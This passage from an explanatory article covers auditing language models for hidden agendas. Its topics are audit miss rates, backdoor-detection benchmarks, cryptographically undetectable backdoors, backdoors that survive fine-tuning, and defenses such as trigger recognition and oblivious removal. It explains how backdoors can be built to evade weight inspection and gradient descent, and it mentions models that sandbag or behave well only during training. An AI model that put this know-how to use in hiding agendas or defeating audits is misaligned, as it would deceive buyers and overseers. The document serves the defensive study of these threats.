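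This is a promising way to work without the original weights, but it was tested under favorable conditions. The researchers trained the tool on transcripts in which each objective was already visible, which a buyer doesn't have, and they chose objectives that no model on the panel had. If several developers shared a political bias, some of it might count as normal for the panel. Harmless peculiarities of the suspect model would also appear in the leftover part.

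### How much a clean result should reassure

Suppose an audit finds nothing. How much less likely is a hidden agenda than before? Let p be the probability of one before the audit, m the miss rate (the chance that the audit finds nothing when there is an agenda) and f the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem,

P(agenda | clean result) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Take p = 1% and f = 0. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows what share of published models has a hidden agenda. If the audit misses 25% of agendas, the probability after a clean result is

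0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.99) ≈ 0.25%.

The audit has made an agenda about four times less likely. But a miss rate of 90% is plausible for an agenda that someone designed to evade the test, and then the result is

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99) ≈ 0.9%.

The buyer has learned almost nothing, even though the audit never accuses a clean model.

The false-alarm rate, f, matters much more for interpreting a bad result than a clean one. If f is 5% and the miss rate is 25%, a clean result still lowers the probability to about 0.27%, but a bad result raises it only to about 13%, because most models that fail the audit are then clean. A buyer who wants reassurance therefore mainly needs to know the miss rate, while the false-alarm rate is important to anyone about to accuse a developer.

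The audit's miss rate depends on what kind of agenda the model might have. Suppose half of all agendas are simple ones that the audit misses 25% of the time, and the other half are designed to evade it and are missed 90% of the time. The audit then misses 57.5% of all agendas, so a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden agenda from 1% to about 0.58%. Of the agendas it misses, 78% are the evasive kind. A second audit with the same abilities would miss about 76% of those left by the first, even if chance errors in the two audits were independent. Repeating similar audits is therefore less and less reassuring, and a buyer would learn more from a test that fails for different reasons.

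### Why measured miss rates may not transfer

An auditor that was right on 75% of the adapters in the neuron study failed on 25%, but that isn't quite its miss rate, since an auditor can also fail by naming the wrong behavior, without declaring the model clean. More importantly, a miss rate taken from a published experiment is specific to the adapters tested.

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested this by varying how backdoors were planted. They examined detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger and detectors that learn to classify whole models as clean or backdoored. Both kinds do well on standard benchmarks, but backdoors were significantly harder to detect when the model had been trained on poisoned data either less or more intensely than usual.

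The result for aggressive training is more surprising than the one for gentle training, which might simply leave a weaker trace. It means that a stronger backdoor isn't necessarily easier to find. A classifier might fail in both cases just because it learned from models trained with the usual setting. An attacker can choose any setting, so a high score on a benchmark that uses only one is little evidence that the classifier would work on the attacker's model.

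AuditBench shows the same dependence among models with the same 14 behaviors. Averaged over tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points there. If a failed audit counted as a clean result, a 22.2% success rate would lower the buyer's estimate only from 1% to about 0.8%.

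Model organisms may also be easier to audit than models with a real agenda. Sheshadri and colleagues list the narrow fine-tuning of AuditBench's models as a limitation. Such fine-tuning leaves the readable traces that Minder and colleagues found, but concerning behavior that develops more diffusely might not. A developer could mix a planted objective into months of ordinary training, and hardly any of the experiments resemble that. The same doubt applies to results on the ICML 2026 benchmark and to Microsoft's February 2026 backdoor scanner.

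A company can get a more relevant estimate of its audit's miss rate by having one team, which knows exactly how the audit works, plant behaviors in a copy of the model the company plans to use while another team tries to find them. In the UK sandbagging game, which worked roughly like this, the auditors did much worse than most benchmark scores would suggest. Even if auditors found all of 20 planted behaviors, the true miss rate for behaviors of that kind could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The exercise would give no estimate for kinds of agenda that the first team hadn't thought of.

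## What can be proved about hidden behavior and its removal

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every kind of agenda, including those nobody thought to test. The most direct proof would be to try every input, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ five-token triggers. At a billion prompts a second, trying each once would take about 300 million years. Even that would cover only triggers with a fixed wording, and Hughes and colleagues expect their vocabulary scan to fail on any others.

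A tester who has a model's weights might be able to prove facts about its behavior without trying every input, just as programmers can prove that a sorting program works without running it on every list. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied how hard this is. Certifying that a network is robust means showing that no small change to an input changes the answer. Detecting a backdoor means determining, roughly, whether there is a trigger that works in every input. Wurm proved that detecting triggers made from a finite set of symbols is complete for a class called Σ₂ᴾ, one level above robustness in the standard ranking of hard problems. Unless that ranking collapses, which few experts expect, even a fast robustness checker would not make trigger detection fast.

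This worst-case result means that no fast method works on every network, but many networks may still be easy to check. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) sketches a proof that editing a model first doesn't avoid the problem, because for any edit that preserves a model's abilities, some backdoored model remains infeasible to verify afterwards.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. In its example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by altering the application very slightly.

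Let h be a model from honest training, h̃ a backdoored one, and T any efficient test that outputs 1 when it finds a model suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

|P(T(h̃) = 1) − P(T(h) = 1)| is negligible.

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of n as n grows.

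An audit then has practically the same chance of a clean result whether or not the backdoor is there. In the formula for a clean audit, this makes the miss rate m equal to 1 − f, and the probability of an agenda after the audit is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)m) = p,

exactly what it was before. For a backdoor of this kind, a clean result is worth nothing.

Whether such backdoors exist depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only query the model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can put one in any model. Their proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The backdoored model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, which lets the attacker choose the output. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse)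 exist, and most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Someone with the weights might notice the signature check, since the construction does not hide it. But they could not efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, whether by scanning the vocabulary or by using gradients to guide the search. Seeing the attacker's past triggers would not help them make a new one, so blocking each trigger after its first use would not stop the attacker.

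This part of the proof covers only inputs, but a user of an open-weight model can also change activations and weights. A user who found the neuron that carries the result of the check could steer it to "valid" and see the planted behavior without a signature, or delete the neuron to stop the behavior. To prevent this, an attacker has to hide the check itself.

### When the tester has the weights

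Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that remain undetectable to someone who has the weights and the training data, but only in very simple networks. One kind has a single hidden layer and computes

h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The g's and b's are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the w's. The attacker trains the model honestly and tampers only with the random numbers. The g's come from a distribution that looks normal but has a secret vector s, for which every gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. This reverses the sign of the whole sum, so the model gives the opposite answer.

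Detecting this backdoor would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A second version, for networks with the more common ReLU activation, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in high-dimensional random data. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the secret, s, by subtracting one from the other.

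These proofs do not cover a transformer trained in the usual way, which changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for this reason. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the construction needs a single layer of weights from a known random distribution, which gives the tester a clear idea of what a clean model looks like. The paper also describes a later extension to arbitrary networks and language models, but this relies on a form of program scrambling that is still impractical.

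*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to a large class of deep feedforward networks. Its guarantee is stronger in one respect, because the distributions of honest and backdoored models are so close that even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester who has all the weights. But this backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs, which others cannot do efficiently. That could matter for a network that recognizes faces or compares documents, but it does not let the owner trigger a chosen behavior such as writing insecure code.

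Nobody has proved whether a backdoor in an ordinarily trained transformer can escape every efficient inspection of its weights. The proofs also don't rule out finding a backdoor by comparing the weights with reference weights. The cosine network has no clean earlier version to compare with, because the attacker tampered with the first random numbers. An attacker who modifies someone else's finished model lacks this protection, because the original model can serve as the reference.

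### Backdoors that survive gradient descent

Fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor that a user can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for any neural network, there is another that computes the same outputs, is larger only by a constant factor, and has a gradient of zero for every loss, so gradient descent never changes its weights. The new network has enough redundancy that slightly altering any single weight leaves every output the same. Each component of a gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, so every component is zero.

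Three limits make this theorem less alarming. A company that fine-tuned such a model for its own work would find that the model learned nothing, which would be very suspicious. The proof also uses units that switch sharply between 0 and 1, whereas a transformer's outputs vary smoothly with its weights. Finally, the proof covers only gradient descent, not edits such as adding noise or pruning, which change many weights at once.

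A more realistic concern is a backdoor that stays fixed while the rest of the model learns. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that most natural versions of the signature backdoor would do this. A user cannot produce a valid signature, so the check fails on every training example. With suitable activations, the check's weights then have zero gradient, as do those of a trigger neuron that is inactive on all clean prompts.

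Pirate training makes other answers much more likely, but it might not stop a signature backdoor, because a valid signature overrides the rest of the model instead of adding a few points to one answer's score. It was still an open question in 2022 whether a backdoor can both survive training and stay hidden from someone reading the weights.

### What poisoned data cannot plant

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power than one who controls the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognizing triggers affects training only through the labels on examples. If training on those examples makes the model follow the rule, a defender with as many labeled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender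 to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The backdoored models did well on the lists they had trained on, but both they and the defender's models were at chance on new ones.

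This is a useful limit on outsiders who slip text into a developer's data, but it does little to protect the buyer of a finished model. The defender in the proof already has labeled examples of triggers, which are usually the hard part to obtain. When Kaneko got the labels from an existing trigger-reconstruction method instead, the defender could learn rules that required up to eight strings to appear together. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. Learning the rule is also a different task from noticing or removing a backdoor.

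The theorem does not cover anyone who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness of training, as a dishonest developer could. Kaneko notes that researchers have already built cryptographic mechanisms into transformer weights.

### A game between attacker and defender

Since it may be impossible to tell whether a model has a backdoor, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task, which is to recognize the trigger when it arrives. They describe this as a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

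1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from some class F.
2. Chance selects the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender gets f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can study the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

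The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could pick an f that is already odd at x* and an f* that is equally odd somewhere else. The defender then could not tell which was the original.

How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of F, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, functions that output 1 when a number is at least some threshold have VC dimension 1. They can label any single number 0 or 1, but with two numbers, they can never label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0.

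Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor, and no defender can do better in general. Winning is nearly certain only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

To see why, suppose the VC dimension is 1,000. Then there are 1,000 inputs that functions in F can label in any way. If D consists of just these inputs, the attacker can flip the label of one of them. This changes only a thousandth of the inputs, and the resulting function belongs to F just as the original does, so the defender has no evidence of the change.

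If ε is one in a million, the defender can label about 200,000 random inputs with the suspect function, learn a new function from them and compare the two functions on the suspicious input. The sample has at most a 20% chance of including any input the attacker altered. With a good enough learning method, the new function is wrong on a random input at most 1,000/200,000 = 0.5% of the time. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, which lowers the overall chance of losing to about 1.5%.

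Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to catch in this game, because the attacker needs a stranger function to produce them. For large models, the guarantee covers only extremely rare backdoors. If a class of networks had a VC dimension of 10 billion, a backdoor would have to change far fewer than one output in 10 billion to be covered. The guarantee would not cover a backdoor triggered by a political topic, because such topics come up much too often.

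### Fast defenses and obfuscation

The general learning method in this proof takes exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning a fast algorithm can, with high probability, learn a close approximation to any function in the class from random examples. The defender can use that algorithm in place of the general method and keep the same strategy, so every efficiently learnable class has a fast defense.

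Defending against a backdoor is sometimes even easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and returns the answer stored at the end of the branch. Among uniformly random inputs, only about one in a billion follows a given branch with 30 tests. If a backdoor changes very few answers, any input whose answer it changes must follow a long branch in either the original tree or the altered one. A random input is unlikely to follow a long branch in the original, so the defender only has to check whether it follows a long one in the altered tree.

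This defense examines how the function reached its answer, much as pruning looks for neurons that are quiet on clean prompts. But a backdoor need not have quiet parts, at least in logical formulas. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula that differs from a simpler one on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula still receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. A search for rarely used parts would therefore miss the backdoor, although rewriting the formula in another form would expose it.

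Christiano and colleagues prove that fast defense is impossible for general programs under two cryptographic assumptions. Their proof covers circuits of polynomial size, whose number of logic gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The first assumption is that one-way functions exist. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation can be done efficiently. This technique scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally large programs that behave the same.

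In the proof, the original function gives answers that look like coin flips to anyone without its key. The backdoored function reverses a single answer, and obfuscation hides the change. Since the defender can't work out the correct answer, they do no noticeably better than guessing.

Neural networks can compute anything that such circuits can, so no fast defense works for every network. But a useful language model is very unlike a scrambled program whose outputs look random. If an agent sends out a user's credentials, a monitor can recognize the problem without knowing exactly what the original model would have done. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though it might obfuscate a model in a looser sense.

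*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) claims a similar limit without assuming obfuscation. If a pseudorandom function (one whose outputs look random without its key) determines which inputs are triggers, no fast algorithm can predict them, and the paper extends this to probes that read activations. This extension looks doubtful for open-weight models. The model has to compute whether an input is a trigger before it can act on it, so the result must appear somewhere in its activations, where a probe could read it unless something like obfuscation hid it.

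The game's positive results are also hard to apply to a dishonest developer, who can choose the trigger and design the whole model around it. Christiano and colleagues raise the same problem about AI systems that learn to behave well only during training, since the trigger for their bad behavior need not be random either.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

For some functions, a user can neutralize a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

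A linear function in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, shows the idea. Suppose the right answer to x is 7x, the numbers wrap around at 101, and a model f gives this answer for every input except the trigger, x = 5. There it outputs 0 instead of 35. To get the answer for x, the user picks a random number r and computes

f(x + r) − f(r).

For a correct linear function, this equals 7(x + r) − 7r = 7x. With x = 5 and r = 40, the user asks the model about 45 and 40. The model answers 12 and 78, and 12 − 78 = −66, which is 35 modulo 101. This is the right answer for the trigger, 5, which the user never gave to the model.

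Each of the two queries, taken alone, is a completely random number, so the attacker can't steer it toward the trigger. If the model is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most 2ε. For ε = 1%, this bound is 2%, and a majority vote over three independent tries reduces it to about 0.1%. The backdoor remains in the model but almost never affects the result.

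This version fails for ordinary real numbers in a bounded region, because x + r can fall outside the region and its distribution depends on x, which the attacker may have chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues instead query the model at two random points on a line through x and extrapolate from its answers to x. Each point alone is uniformly distributed over the region. They repeat this and take the median to protect against occasional bad answers. For a linear function of n variables, the number of queries doesn't depend on n, while learning the function from scratch takes at least about n examples. However, the method can magnify small errors in the model by a factor of about n.

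A similar method works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on the line. The errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, leaving out constants. With n = 100 variables and degree d = 3, that factor is 729 million, so the model would have to be extremely accurate to begin with.

The third class consists of "Fourier-heavy" functions, whose inputs are each +1 or −1. Each function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs, and every nonzero weight exceeds some minimum size. The class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. The method queries the suspect model to find which products matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data to build a new model. Any sufficiently accurate suspect model would have led to essentially the same new model.

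None of these methods assumes that the model is honest. The user can check its average accuracy on random examples. The methods mainly assume that the task's right answers are close to a function of one of these types and that its inputs are uniformly distributed. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such restriction is necessary, because with only query access, no method that works for every distribution of inputs can in general be much more efficient than training a new model.

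Language models are not known to meet these conditions. Prompts are far from uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that good answers to them are close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a Fourier-heavy function. No known method computes the answer to one prompt from the answers to several random, unrelated prompts. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader classes of real-world tasks qualify.

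Rewording a prompt several times and taking a vote lacks the same guarantee, because all the versions stay close to the original and a backdoor triggered by the topic would affect them all. Adding random noise to an input and averaging the outputs has the same weakness, because an attacker can corrupt the model's behavior on all nearby inputs. Empirical removal methods tested on language models have no comparable proof, and LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictions from activations.

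### Proving that training was honest

A developer could reduce the need for detection by proving how it trained the model. Cryptographic methods let one party prove to another that it ran an agreed computation correctly, an option Goldwasser and colleagues discussed in 2022. The cosine network shows that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. The client could supply them, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest.

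Such a proof takes the developer considerably more work than the training itself. It also requires the client to specify the training algorithm and data in advance, which a company that downloads a finished model hasn't done. If the agreed data contained poisoned examples, the developer could prove that it had followed every step correctly and still deliver a model with a backdoor.
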